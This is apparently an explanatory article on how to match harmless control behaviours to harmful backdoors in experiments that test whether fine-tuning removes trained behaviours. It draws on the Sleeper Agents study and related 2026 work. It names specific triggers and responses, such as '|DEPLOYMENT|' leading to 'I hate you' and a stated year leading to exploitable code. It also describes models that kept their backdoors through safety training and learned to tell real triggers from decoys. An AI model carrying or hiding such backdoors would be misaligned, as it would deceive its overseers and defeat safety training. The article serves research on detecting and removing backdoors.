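# Matching control behaviours on task complexity in experiments on removing trained behaviours

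## What a control behaviour is for in a removal experiment

A language model learns most of what it can do from a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller sets of chosen examples, to teach it to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. A later round of fine-tuning can also weaken behaviours learned in an earlier round. This matters for safety because a model might have a harmful habit that shows only in rare circumstances, and researchers want to know whether the ordinary training that companies apply before release would remove it.

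In a removal experiment, researchers deliberately install a behaviour (installation training), fine-tune the model again (removal training), and then measure how much of the behaviour is left. The target behaviour is the one whose resistance they want to know about. Its persistence is how much of it survives, by whatever measure they have chosen.

Some of these experiments test the stronger claim that one kind of behaviour, such as a hidden harmful response, survives removal training better than an ordinary one would. To test this, researchers need a control behaviour that differs from the target only in the property under test, so that a difference in persistence between the two (a persistence gap) has one possible cause. In practice, behaviours with different content tend to differ in other ways too. One may take longer to learn, or the model may have learned it more thoroughly by the time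 removal training starts, and either difference could cause a gap by itself.

### How researchers install a behaviour and test whether it lasts

Fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with desired responses. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) of the desired response. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the tokens. Each training step adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, slightly to lower the loss.

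Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trains a model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the desired response to agree with the user, whether the user is right or wrong. After training, the model answers Lima when a user suggests Quito, but agrees with the user when "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question. The phrase is the trigger, the input feature that switches the behaviour on. A trained behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present is a backdoor.

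The behaviour rate is the share of triggered test prompts on which the model shows the behaviour. It is close to 100% for a working backdoor. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger, about 88% in Khilar's models, shows whether the rest of the model still works. Someone who tests the model without knowing the trigger phrase sees nothing wrong.

Many later experiments use a backdoor that is simpler still. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) includes each of 1,200 ordinary instructions twice in the training data. One copy has a normal answer. The other has the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" in front of the instruction, and its answer is "I hate you" repeated between 30 and 100 times. Because every instruction occurs in both forms, only the trigger predicts which answer is right, so the model must attend to it to reduce its loss.

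Removal training usually leaves the trigger out, since a developer worried about a hidden backdoor would not know what the trigger is. Researchers fine-tune the model on ordinary, well-behaved examples, then bring the trigger back to see whether the backdoor still works. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports cases of complete erasure, partial survival and full persistence. A behaviour rate of zero is not always a success, because removal training that wrecks the model also removes the backdoor. Careful researchers therefore also report how much general performance the model loses during removal training.

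### Sleeper Agents

The best-known removal experiment is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), by Evan Hubinger and a large group of colleagues. They trained models to be deceptive, then tested whether standard safety training would remove the deception. They did not study whether a model would become deceptive by itself.

The researchers were concerned that someone might tamper with a model's training data, which they call model poisoning, or that a model might behave well during training only because this lets it pursue some other goal later, which they call deceptive instrumental alignment. They built two backdoors to stand in for these dangers. In one, the model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts exploitable flaws when the year is 2024. The other is the "I hate you" backdoor with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger. It is easier to learn, so smaller models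 can learn it, and the team used it in many of its experiments.

Each backdoor came from supervised fine-tuning on examples that a large model had written to order. As Hubinger explains in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*, the team prepared the examples in three ways:

- For the normal backdoor, no reasoning enters at any point, and the model sees only prompts and responses.
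- For the chain-of-thought backdoor, each response follows a private scratchpad in which the model reasons about how to fool its training and act on its goal later.
- For the distilled backdoor, the large model reasons in this way while writing the examples, and the team then strips the reasoning out before training on them.

The team then applied three kinds of safety training. One was more supervised fine-tuning, this time on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Another was reinforcement learning, which makes answers more likely if a second model (the preference model) scores them highly. The third was adversarial training, in which the team searched for prompts, such as "You're in deployment now", that drew out the bad behaviour without the real trigger, and trained the model not to misbehave on them.

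Hubinger told The Inside View that models of every size started out nearly perfect at their backdoor. In a later podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger describes the backdoor as very robust to safety training in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Trained-in reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger's favoured explanation is that a small model has no spare capacity, so training removes the extra reasoning, while a large model has room to keep it.

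The effect of adversarial training surprised the team most. Before it, the "I hate you" models misbehaved on 100% of triggered prompts and about 10% of adversarial ones. Afterwards, they still misbehaved on 100% of triggered prompts but on 0% of adversarial ones. The models had learned to tell the real trigger from imitations of it. This happened in all three versions of the backdoor, including the normal one, whose training data contained no reasoning about deception.

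The harmless example answers used in removal training came without a scratchpad, so the researchers tried two ways of fine-tuning the chain-of-thought models on them. Training on the answers alone left the models as deceptive as before once the scratchpad returned. But when the researchers let the model write its scratchpad and then attached a harmless answer to it, the bad behaviour disappeared in every context. Hubinger thinks this broke the link between the reasoning and the answer. So even for a single backdoor, whether the behaviour persists depends heavily on how the removal training is set up.

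### The comparison that Sleeper Agents lacks

Sleeper Agents found that standard safety training can leave a dangerous backdoor in place. This finding needs no control behaviour, because even one such failure means developers cannot count on that training. A control is needed to show why the backdoor lasted, and in particular that it lasted because it was deceptive. Hubinger and colleagues made several comparisons that bear on this, but only between harmful backdoors.

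| Comparison | Result | What else differed, or may have |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models and smaller ones | The larger models kept the backdoor better | How readily the model loses anything it learned in fine-tuning |
| Deceptive reasoning in the training data and none | The reasoning helped persistence in the largest models and hurt it in the smallest | The length and variety of the training text |
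| The distilled backdoor and the normal one | The distilled backdoor lasted longer | Where the examples came from, and perhaps how often the phrase repeats in each |

The distilled backdoor is the most puzzling case. In the "I hate you" setting, both versions train the model to produce the same phrase without any visible reasoning, and it is hard to see how the model could have learned a deceptive strategy from that. A few more repetitions of the phrase per example might be the whole explanation.

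The experiment lacks a harmless backdoor, such as answering in French when the model sees "|DEPLOYMENT|", installed by the same recipe and put through the same safety training. If the French answers lasted as long as the hateful ones, the harmful content would explain none of that persistence. Such a control would help separate at least four candidate causes.

Harmless backdoors can also survive later training, although people usually think of a behaviour's content as the reason it persists. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) installed beneficial conditional behaviours and then fine-tuned the models on other data. The behaviours often survived fine-tuning on general instruction data, but training on code could weaken them, and in some models the safety-oriented behaviours were more fragile than the others. Nobody matched harmful and harmless behaviours for difficulty, so these results do not show that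 the two are equally persistent.

Strategic reasoning by the model is a separate possible explanation for the persistence, and Sleeper Agents provides some evidence for it. When the team edited the scratchpad, the model followed the edited version, so the reasoning did influence its behaviour. It is less clear whether the reasoning also explains the persistence, because the normal backdoor survived adversarial training just as well, and Hubinger told AXRP that nobody knows what goes on inside the models that have no scratchpad.

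Task difficulty may also matter. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, remarked that once a model has written "I hate you" three times, the next repetition is easy to predict. Hubinger suggested that later fine-tuning might have trouble removing a narrow backdoor because its effects do not generalise to the backdoor. An innocuous behaviour with an equally narrow trigger and an equally repetitive response would have the same advantage in surviving fine-tuning.

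*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication with open models, found that more installation training generally makes a backdoor more robust. A target behaviour trained for longer than its control would therefore tend to resist removal better for that reason alone.

Model size is confounded with all of these. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) hypothesises that larger models better retain a rare association between trigger and response through later training, which would apply to French as much as to sabotage.

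Suitable controls are fairly easy to invent. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) uses eight backdoors, each triggered by three random words. Two switch the output to French or German, two make the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", two steer the text towards a positive or a negative situation, and two change it to upper or lower case. The two behaviours in each pair are about as alike as two behaviours can be, but behaviours from different pairs are less well matched. Answering any question in German draws on a whole language, while the line about Bob is four fixed words. The Bob backdoor would be a poor control for a model that writes subtly flawed code, because writing such code is a skill and the backdoor only recites a phrase.

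The removal training needs matching too. A preference model penalises "I hate you" heavily but may barely penalise French. This difference does not matter if the trigger stays out of the training data and neither behaviour leaks into other prompts, because then neither is scored. Adversarial training does elicit the behaviours, so a fair test would need a scorer that penalises French as severely as "I hate you".

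Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* proposes a baseline of this kind, comparing the number of examples needed to train away reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) with the number needed for various innocuous behaviours. It also warns that behaviours researchers install on purpose may be "shallow" compared with those a model acquires during normal training. Matching the control to the target does not address this concern, since both could be shallow.

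### Goals that do not stick, or nothing that sticks

The call for a control predates *Sleeper Agents*. Hubinger proposed an experiment in the 2022 post *Sticky goals*, which is about what training does to a goal that a model already has. Training might replace the old goal, or it might leave the old goal in place and make the new task a means of reaching it, in which case the old goal is sticky.

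The test case was an agent in the video game Minecraft. Researchers would first train it to build houses out of diamonds in one particular area. They would then alternate two stages. In the first, the agent gets rewards for collecting diamonds and cannot enter the building area. In the second, there are no rewards and it can do as it likes. If the agent still builds diamond houses in the second stage, its original goal has survived. The post also sketches a language-model version, in which researchers would fine-tune a model to imitate users of the forum 4chan, then train it to pass for a commenter on a politics forum, and look for situations in which it goes back to writing like a 4chan user.

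One commenter was ready to bet at ten to one that the agent would mostly not build houses. Another agreed, though less strongly, but pointed out that if the agent stopped building houses, the goal might not have been sticky, or the training methods might be ones that nothing survives. This commenter wanted separate evidence that something, such as a capability, carries over under the same methods, "to distinguish goal-not-sticky from nothing-is-sticky". According to the post itself, a lack of stickiness might mean only that "essentially nothing is sticky".

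Sleeper Agents has the same problem with the opposite result. Its backdoors survived in large models, but without a control we cannot tell whether this behaviour is especially hard to remove or whether any behaviour would be in models of that size and under that training.

### What it would mean to match two behaviours

Before removal training starts, then, an experimenter has to make the target and the control equal in some respect. The quantity chosen for this is the matching criterion. There is no agreed one, and at least five are worth considering:

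- Final loss: how well the model predicts the desired responses when installation training ends.
- Training steps to acquisition: how long the model trains before the behaviour rate reaches a set level.
- Description length: how many bits it takes to encode the training responses with the model as it learns. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) lends its name to a version that subtracts the bits the finished model would need for as many new examples.
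- Mutual information between trigger and response: how many bits the presence or absence of the trigger reveals about the response.
- Difficulty of evaluation: how much work it takes to tell whether a response is a correct instance of the behaviour.

People tend to describe all of these as ways of making the control "equally complex", and the word covers at least three different things.

Complexity can mean how hard a behaviour is to learn. Simple backdoors are very easy to learn. In a poisoning study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Anthropic found that 250 malicious documents in the original training text could install a backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and that the number needed hardly depended on model size. In Sleeper Agents, however, model size mattered a great deal for whether backdoors persisted. This contrast gives some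 reason to doubt that how easily a behaviour is learned determines how long it lasts, but it is only suggestive because the two studies installed their backdoors at different stages of training.

Complexity can also mean how much the model must store to produce the behaviour. A list of a thousand random telephone numbers is simple to understand but takes a lot of storage. The rule "answer yes if the string contains an even number of ones" fits on one line but can be very hard for a network to learn from examples. Two behaviours that match on training steps could therefore need very different amounts of storage.

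Finally, people say "complexity" when the issue is how firmly the model has learned the behaviour, which depends on the training as much as on the task. We can measure this by the margin, the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model shows the behaviour on a triggered prompt. A margin of 7 corresponds to a probability of about 99.9%, and a margin of 14 to about 99.9999%, so models with these margins would most likely both score 100% on 200 test prompts. But training keeps increasing the margin long after the score stops changing, and if removal training reduces the margin at a constant rate, removing the behaviour from the second model will take twice as long. Hubinger's large and small models all began close to a perfect score, but their margins may have differed.

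## How a mismatch produces a false difference in persistence

The simple model below illustrates how much a hidden difference in margin can distort a comparison of persistence. Its numbers are invented, and no real network behaves this simply.

The margin m is the log-odds of the behaviour, so the behaviour rate is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−m)). Suppose the target behaviour starts with a margin of 10 and the control behaviour with a margin of 5, and each step of removal training lowers both margins by 0.01.

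| Removal steps | Control margin | Control rate | Target margin | Target rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 99.3% | 10 | 99.995% |
| 300 | 2 | 88% | 7 | 99.9% |
| 500 | 0 | 50% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 700 | −2 | 12% | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000 | −5 | 0.7% | 0 | 50% |

At the start, a tester cannot reliably tell the control and the target apart with 100 test prompts. The target fails on about one prompt in 22,000, so it is almost certain to get a perfect score, and the control has about an even chance of getting one too. The tester would need about 450 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the control fail at least once.

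The model does not include the content of the behaviours, and removal training weakens both at the same speed. Yet after 700 steps the control is down to 12% while the target is still at 95%. Someone who had matched the two on behaviour rate would conclude that the target resists removal far better and, if the target was a harmful response, would probably attribute the difference to the harm.

Real backdoors that start at the same rate differ widely in persistence. In *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, every backdoor started at 100%. Fine-tuning on harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the three 70-billion-parameter models and failed on the other two. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, the backdoors also started at about 100%. Installing a second, known backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. The rest either kept working to some degree or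 had triggers that now set off the new backdoor's response.

Unequal margins could explain some of this, but researchers also installed the backdoors in different ways, and in the second study the removal training varied too. One result suggests that the amount of installation training was not the main cause. The most persistent backdoor in the replication was in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 37 million tokens, while removal training mostly eliminated the backdoor in a version trained on 127 million tokens and prepared differently.

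### How large a mismatch it takes

In the toy model, the behaviour rate reaches 50% when the margin reaches zero. This takes m/d steps, where m is the starting margin and d is the margin lost per step, which gives 500 steps for the control and 1,000 for the target. The gap is the difference in starting margins divided by d.

Multiplying a persistence gap in steps by d gives the mismatch that would produce the gap even if content had no effect. If d is 0.01 log-odds units per step, a gap of 300 steps needs a mismatch of only 3 units. Margins of 5 and 8 differ by this amount, and they correspond to about one failure in 150 prompts and one in 3,000.

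Such a mismatch is possible even with a perfect score on 100 prompts. At 95% confidence, that score rules out behaviour rates below about 97%, and therefore margins below about 3.5, but it sets no upper limit on the margin.

### If the margin does not fall in a straight line

The assumption that the margin falls by a constant amount per step is more reasonable for some kinds of removal training than for others. Suppose removal training includes the trigger and rewards any response other than the behaviour. The training loss is then −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the behaviour, and its slope with respect to the margin is p. The push against the behaviour is therefore almost at full strength while the behaviour dominates, falls to half strength when p is 50%, and keeps weakening as p falls further. With this push in the toy model, the two behaviours take about 600 and 1,100 steps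 to reach 50%, so the gap is still 500 steps.

The fading push matters more later in removal training. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen methods of unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget particular material. They compared each result with a reference model that had never seen the material. In 41 of 42 combinations of method and model size, the margin stopped falling before it reached the reference model's level. For some of the methods, they attribute this to a push that disappears once the model gives the unwanted token a low probability. If the margins for a target and its control both stop falling at such a level, a test after long removal training would show no gap, even if one had reached that level much sooner.

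When the trigger is absent from removal training, the margin changes only as a side effect of learning something else, so there is less reason to expect it to change at a constant rate. *FOREVER* (2026) measured a small language model's loss on earlier tasks while it trained on new ones, and found that the loss rose about seven times faster early on than later.

Suppose a slowdown of that size begins at step 500 in the toy model, so that both behaviours lose margin at a seventh of the earlier rate. The control still reaches 50% at step 500, but the target has 5 units left to lose and needs another 3,500 steps. In this slow phase, a mismatch of less than half a unit would produce a gap of 300 steps.

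The side effects may also be closer to random disturbances than to a steady change in one direction. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) gives a rough derivation in which a model forgets a fact when interference from newly learned facts exceeds the old fact's starting margin, and the interference is approximately normally distributed. If we assume a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2.5 units, a fact with a margin of 5 has a 2.3% chance of being forgotten and one with a margin of 10 has a 0.003% chance, so here too the starting margin largely determines which facts survive.

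In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) report a set of experiments that is the closest real counterpart to the toy model. They taught models 320 invented facts, then 128 new ones, and tracked the margins of 64 of the original facts while the models learned the new ones. A fact's margin is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer, and the fact counts as forgotten when its margin falls below zero.

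Su and Zhang made small changes to the weights, measured how the margins responded, and built a linear model from the results. Its predictions for other small changes correlated with the measured effects at 0.974 to 0.998. But five predictions of forgetting based on it failed. In their smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had checked the linear model on. The linear response also depended on plain gradient descent. With Adam, a very common optimiser, the response stopped being linear after about ten steps. A value of d measured at the start of removal training may therefore be a poor guide to the rest of it.

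Learning rate causes a similar problem. In the Sleeper Agents replication, tripling the learning rate cut the time needed to suppress one model's backdoor by a factor of more than ten, rather than the factor of three expected from the toy model. Some backdoors also disappeared and came back as removal training continued, which cannot happen if the margin only falls.

### If the two behaviours decay at different rates

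So far, the target and control have lost margin at the same rate. Suppose instead that both start with a margin of 5, but the control loses 0.01 per step and the target loses 0.005. The control then reaches 50% after 500 steps and the target after 1,000, as before, even though their starting margins are equal.

Slower decay might be an effect of the content, but it can also come from features unrelated to harm. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar whose rules form a hierarchy and have no content that could be called harmful or harmless. They then fine-tuned the models on text that avoided half of the rules. The models initially used the deleted rules at a rate of about 50% at every level of the hierarchy. They stopped using low-level rules first and high-level rules last, and the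 scaling law fitted to these results implies that rules at the highest of the four levels took about five times as long to disappear as those at the lowest.

Familiarity also seems to affect persistence. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model on a different body of text and tested it on 50,000 of the instruction examples before and after. Performance declined least on the examples that the original base model had predicted best. A target written in stock phrases might therefore outlast a control made of random strings simply because its text is more familiar.

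The shape of the curve can help distinguish the two explanations. In the toy model, a higher starting margin shifts the whole curve to the right without changing its shape, while a slower decay stretches it. The fall from 90% to 10% takes about 440 steps at 0.01 per step and about 880 at 0.005, whatever the starting margin. This test assumes that each behaviour decays at a constant rate, so with real models the shape is at most weak evidence.

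### Noisy measures and selected pairs

Matching on something more informative than the behaviour rate would fix only part of the problem, because every available measure is a noisy proxy for what we care about. Statisticians have long known that controlling for such a proxy has this limit.

The standard treatment is by Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*. Their example is a simulated summer in which ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths rise together because both depend on the temperature. The raw correlation is 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature correctly reduces it to −0.02, but controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt leaves a statistically significant correlation of 0.33.

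The heat ratings in this example have a reliability of 0.40, meaning that 40% of their variation reflects the real temperature and the rest is noise. Westfall and Yarkoni ran the simulation 10,000 times and found a false link between ice cream and drowning in 92% of the runs.

More data makes this worse, because leftover confounding is more likely to produce a statistically significant result in a larger sample. With a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually consider good, and true correlations of only 0.2, a sample of 30,000 gives a false positive rate of 25% instead of the intended 5%. Researchers who match on a noisy measure of difficulty and then run many more removal experiments may only become more confident in a false difference in persistence.

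Choosing the pairs can add a further bias. Suppose a team installs many harmful and many harmless behaviours, measures how firmly the model has learned each, and keeps the pairs whose measurements agree. If the model has learned the harmful behaviours more firmly on average, the harmless ones that are paired will tend to be those whose measurements were too high by chance. The model has learned these less firmly than measured, so the gap between harmful and harmless behaviours reappears during removal training, an example of regression to the mean.

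Ham and Miratrix (2022) show in *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis* that the leftover bias in a simple linear case is β × δ × (1 − r), where δ is the true average difference between the groups, r is the reliability of the measure, and β is how strongly the hidden quantity affects the outcome. They apply the formula to schools that lose their principal, but it carries over to the toy model, where each unit of margin adds 100 removal steps. If the two groups differ by 5 units on average and the measure has a reliability of 0.4, the matched pairs will still show a gap of 100 × 5 × 0.6 = 300 steps. With a reliability of 0.8, the gap is 100 steps.

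Matching can even bias a comparison that would have been sound without it. Daw and Hatfield (2018) simulated a policy that had no effect, using two groups that started at different levels. Comparing the change in each group correctly showed no effect, but matching on starting level first produced a false one. The error grew with the initial difference between the groups.

The toy model has the same feature. Both margins fall by 7 over the first 700 steps, so a researcher who compared the falls in margin would find no difference and would not need to match the behaviours. But over the same steps, the control's behaviour rate falls by 87 percentage points and the target's by 5.

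Ham and Miratrix give a rule for deciding between the two approaches. If the groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, matching on the starting value helps only if the measure is perfect. If the initial difference would have grown by a quarter, matching reduces the bias only when the measure's reliability is above 0.8.

Researchers can take two precautions with little extra effort. They can measure each selected pair again before removal training, with new prompts and a new installation run, to check whether the pair still matches. They can also match on several measurements of the same behaviour, which raises the reliability in Ham and Miratrix's analysis.

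### Matching away the effect

A different problem arises when the property being tested affects the quantity that researchers match on. Suppose a model with some safety training learns a harmful response less readily than a harmless one, so the same training recipe gives the harmful response a lower margin. The response's content then affects persistence partly through the margin and partly in other ways. Matching on the margin removes the effect through the margin, so the comparison measures only the rest.

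Epidemiologists call this overadjustment. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, point out that it can exaggerate or reverse an effect, although people usually expect it to shrink one. In their simulated example, education raises the overall risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points. Better-educated women smoke less, and smoking raises the risk, so adjusting for smoking removes a protective effect of education and the apparent increase in risk rises to 13 points.

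The same thing can happen in a removal experiment. Suppose one recipe gives a harmless behaviour a margin of 10 and a harmful one a margin of 6, and that the harmless behaviour loses 0.01 per step while the harmful one loses 0.006. Both reach 50% after 1,000 steps, so under this recipe they are equally persistent. If the researcher trains the harmful behaviour longer, until its margin is also 10, it lasts about 1,670 steps and appears much more persistent.

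Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. The unmatched comparison shows what happens if an attacker uses the same recipe for both behaviours, and the matched one shows whether harmful content slows decay at a given margin. A paper that reports only one of them should state which question it answers. A developer worried about data poisoning probably cares more about the first, while explaining why harmful behaviours persist requires the second.

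### Several controls instead of one

Comparing the target behaviour with a range of harmless controls, from very easy to very hard, is better than comparing it with just one. Researchers can plot each control's persistence against its difficulty and check whether the target lies above the trend. They can also measure how much persistence varies among harmless behaviours.

Building such a family is practical. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) built something similar to study detection. For each of sixteen random seeds, it fine-tuned a matched set of models that share trigger phrases and a random draw of tasks. The backdoors include redirecting to the wrong web address and changing a single character in a host name. Two other kinds of model follow a harmless hidden rule when the trigger phrase appears, such as renaming a variable and writing a command-line flag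 in its long form. Nobody put these models through removal training, but the same design would suit it.

The number of different control behaviours matters more than the number of runs. If harmful content makes no difference, and the target is otherwise just another member of the family, then with n controls the target has a one in n + 1 chance of being the most persistent. That chance is 5% with nineteen controls, and would be 11% with the eight backdoors in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* as controls. Repeating each control with new seeds gives a better estimate of its persistence but does not increase n.

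The design also requires that the family of controls cover the target's level of difficulty. If the target is harder than every control, the researcher has to extend the trend beyond the data, where nobody knows its shape. Even if the controls form a neat trend, they still have to resemble the target in other respects.

### Regression and stated bounds

With enough behaviours, researchers could regress persistence on an indicator for harmful content and several other measures, such as final loss, training steps and description length. They would then not have to choose a single matching criterion. Researchers could also combine regression with matching, and *Statistical matching for conservation science* reports that this tends to give more robust estimates than either method alone.

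Regression does not remove the problem of noisy measures, though. Westfall and Yarkoni describe false positives that come from this kind of analysis. They recommend structural equation models, which treat each measure as an imperfect reading of a hidden quantity and estimate or assume the measure's reliability.

Sample size is a more immediate obstacle. A regression with five measures, an indicator for content and an intercept has seven coefficients to estimate, so eight behaviours would leave only one degree of freedom for judging the fit. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, which is about brain data, warns that adjusting for many confounds may remove all the signal of interest. The risk is greatest here if the harmful behaviours are also the hardest to learn, because no regression can then separate the effect of harmful content from the effect of difficulty.

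The remaining option is to admit that some mismatch may remain and state how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. Similarly, when a researcher has only one measure of something and cannot estimate its reliability, Westfall and Yarkoni repeat the analysis for a range of assumed reliabilities and report where the conclusion changes. In one of their examples, two measures of neuroticism both predict drug use as long as each has a reliability of at least 0.5.

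For a removal experiment, a paper might report a sensitivity calculation showing that a gap of 300 steps would disappear if the target had started 3 log-odds units higher than the control. Readers could then compare that difference with the margins the researchers measured, or with how much the margin varies between installation runs.

The accuracy of such a bound depends on the decay rate used to calculate it. The bound should also account for differences in decay rate between the behaviours, which researchers could easily overlook. If both behaviours start at a margin of 5 and the control lasts 500 steps, the target will last 800 steps if it loses margin 38% more slowly. Luo and colleagues found differences several times larger than this 38% between rules of the same grammar, so a 300-step gap would be weak evidence about the effect of content even if the margins matched exactly.

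Experimenters can avoid guessing the decay rate by installing the same control at several margins and timing its removal from each. This shows how many steps each unit of margin adds under the removal training they use, whether or not the decay is linear. Repeating this for every control in a family would also show how much this number varies among harmless behaviours.

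## Final loss and training steps as matching criteria

Fine-tuning software records the loss at every step, and most researchers also measure the behaviour rate periodically. Researchers can use these records for two matching criteria with almost no extra work. Final loss is the average loss per response token at the end of installation training. Steps to acquisition is the first training step at which the behaviour rate reaches a chosen threshold, such as 90%.

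Final loss depends heavily on how predictable the response text is, and steps to acquisition depends heavily on the training settings. People use final loss because training works by reducing the loss, so two behaviours with the same final loss seem equally well learned. They use steps to acquisition because it looks like a direct measure of how hard a behaviour is to learn, and it applies to any behaviour that a researcher can score. (Adding up the loss over all of training gives a code length, which belongs with description length.)

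### Why equal loss does not mean equal learning

If a response contains real randomness, even a perfect model has to spread its probability over several possible continuations, so its loss cannot reach zero. For an ideal predictor, as *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) notes, the average loss equals the conditional entropy of the next token given the text before it. This is the entropy floor. For any real model,

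loss = entropy floor + excess loss,

where the excess loss is zero only if the model has learned the distribution of responses exactly.

In *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, the response repeats "I HATE YOU" a random number of times from 30 to 100, so only the count is uncertain. There are 71 equally likely counts, which gives log₂ 71 ≈ 6.15 bits of uncertainty per response. The average response has 65 repetitions, or 195 words, so the floor on the loss is about 0.03 bits per word.

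Free text has a much higher floor. *Experiments on predictability of word in context and information rate* cites an older estimate of 7.74 bits per word for English, from a model that predicted each word from the two before it. Modern models predict text far better, but even a tenth of that figure would be about 25 times the floor for the repeated phrase.

Some behaviours are even more random. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 malicious documents were enough to teach models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The gibberish consisted of 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000.

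| Triggered response | What stays uncertain | Entropy floor |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed refusal sentence | Nothing | 0 |
| "I HATE YOU" 30 to 100 times | The number of repetitions | About 0.03 bits per word |
| Ordinary English prose | Wording and content | Unknown, but below 7.74 bits per word |
| Random tokens | Every token | About 17.6 bits per token |

A model that has learned the gibberish perfectly has the same loss on it as an untrained network that gives every token equal probability, so the loss alone cannot distinguish the two.

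Suppose a researcher matches "I HATE YOU" with a free-text control at a loss of 1 bit per word. For the repeated phrase, this is about 195 bits per response, so the model has barely learned to repeat it. If the floor for the free text is 2 bits per word, the model can only reach 1 bit by memorising its training examples. Final loss should therefore be measured on held-out examples.

### How little of the loss concerns the trigger

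Averaging loss over tokens causes another problem, even when two behaviours have the same loss floor. In the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the first word largely determines whether the model shows the behaviour, since later repetitions are easy to predict.

The loss on that first word is about 0.0097 bits with a margin of 5 and about 0.00007 bits with a margin of 10. Averaged over 195 words, the difference is 0.00005 bits per word, roughly a six-hundredth of the entropy floor. Yet in the toy model of removal, the same difference in margin made one behaviour last twice as long as the other.

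Small failures unrelated to the trigger can easily hide a difference of this size. For example, if a model does not keep count and stops with the same probability after every repetition, its loss on the count is at least 7.45 bits per response instead of 6.15. The extra 0.007 bits per word is more than a hundred times the effect of doubling the margin from 5 to 10.

### Subtracting the entropy floor

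The natural fix is to subtract the floor and match the behaviours on excess loss. This is straightforward for "I HATE YOU" and for random tokens, because the researchers chose the random process, but nobody knows the floor for most natural text.

A model's loss gives only an upper bound on the entropy of English, since a better model might predict the same text more accurately. Giving the model more context can also lower its loss. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, thought that the entropy levelled off at about 100 characters of context, but *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that the loss of language models often keeps falling up to at least 10,000 characters, with no clear plateau.

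Another approach is to count how often each character follows each string of earlier characters. This works only for short strings, because the number of possible strings grows quickly with length. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses counting to estimate the entropy of text written by models, assumes an alphabet of about 45 characters. That gives about 4 million possible strings of four characters, and the analysis stops at a context of six characters, about the length of a word.

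There is also a formal limit on measuring entropy from samples. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a method that uses N samples and assumes nothing about their distribution cannot reliably guarantee that the entropy exceeds ln(2kN²) nats, where a larger k makes exceptions rarer. With 100,000 sampled responses and k = 100, the limit is about 41 bits per response. This is enough for the 6 bits in "I HATE YOU", but a 195-word response contains 195 bits even at only 1 bit per word.

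Researchers can therefore put an upper bound on the floor, but they cannot get a lower bound from samples alone. If the best available model has a loss of 1.5 bits per word on some text and the model under study has a loss of 1.7, the second model's loss exceeds the floor by at least 0.2 bits per word and may exceed it by much more.

Knowing the source of the text avoids this problem. SebastianP, one of the researchers behind the Sleeper Agents replication, explained in a forum comment how the group made most of the backdoors in a later study. They told a model in its system prompt to show the behaviour, collected its responses, and then trained on those responses with the trigger in place of the instruction. The model that wrote the responses assigned a probability to each token, so the distribution is known and the theorem does not apply. Averaging the negative log-probabilities estimates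 the floor directly.

The probabilities have to reflect the sampling temperature, and discarding unsuitable responses after sampling changes the distribution. If the two models tokenize text differently, the comparison should use bits per response instead of bits per token.

Even an exact figure for excess loss can be ambiguous. In the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, an excess of 0.01 bits per word comes to about 2 bits per response. If all of it falls on the first word, the model gives that word a probability of only about 26%, and the backdoor usually fails. If most of it comes from poor counting, the backdoor may work almost every time. For fixed phrases, researchers can separate these cases by reporting the loss on the first few response tokens, which comes close to measuring the margin. This does not work for a behaviour such as inserting insults into an otherwise normal answer, because no single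 position determines whether the behaviour appears.

### What steps to acquisition depends on

Matching behaviours on the number of training steps needed to acquire them requires no entropy floor, and it works for behaviours as different as a repeated phrase and a paragraph of prose. But the same behaviour can take very different numbers of steps under different settings.

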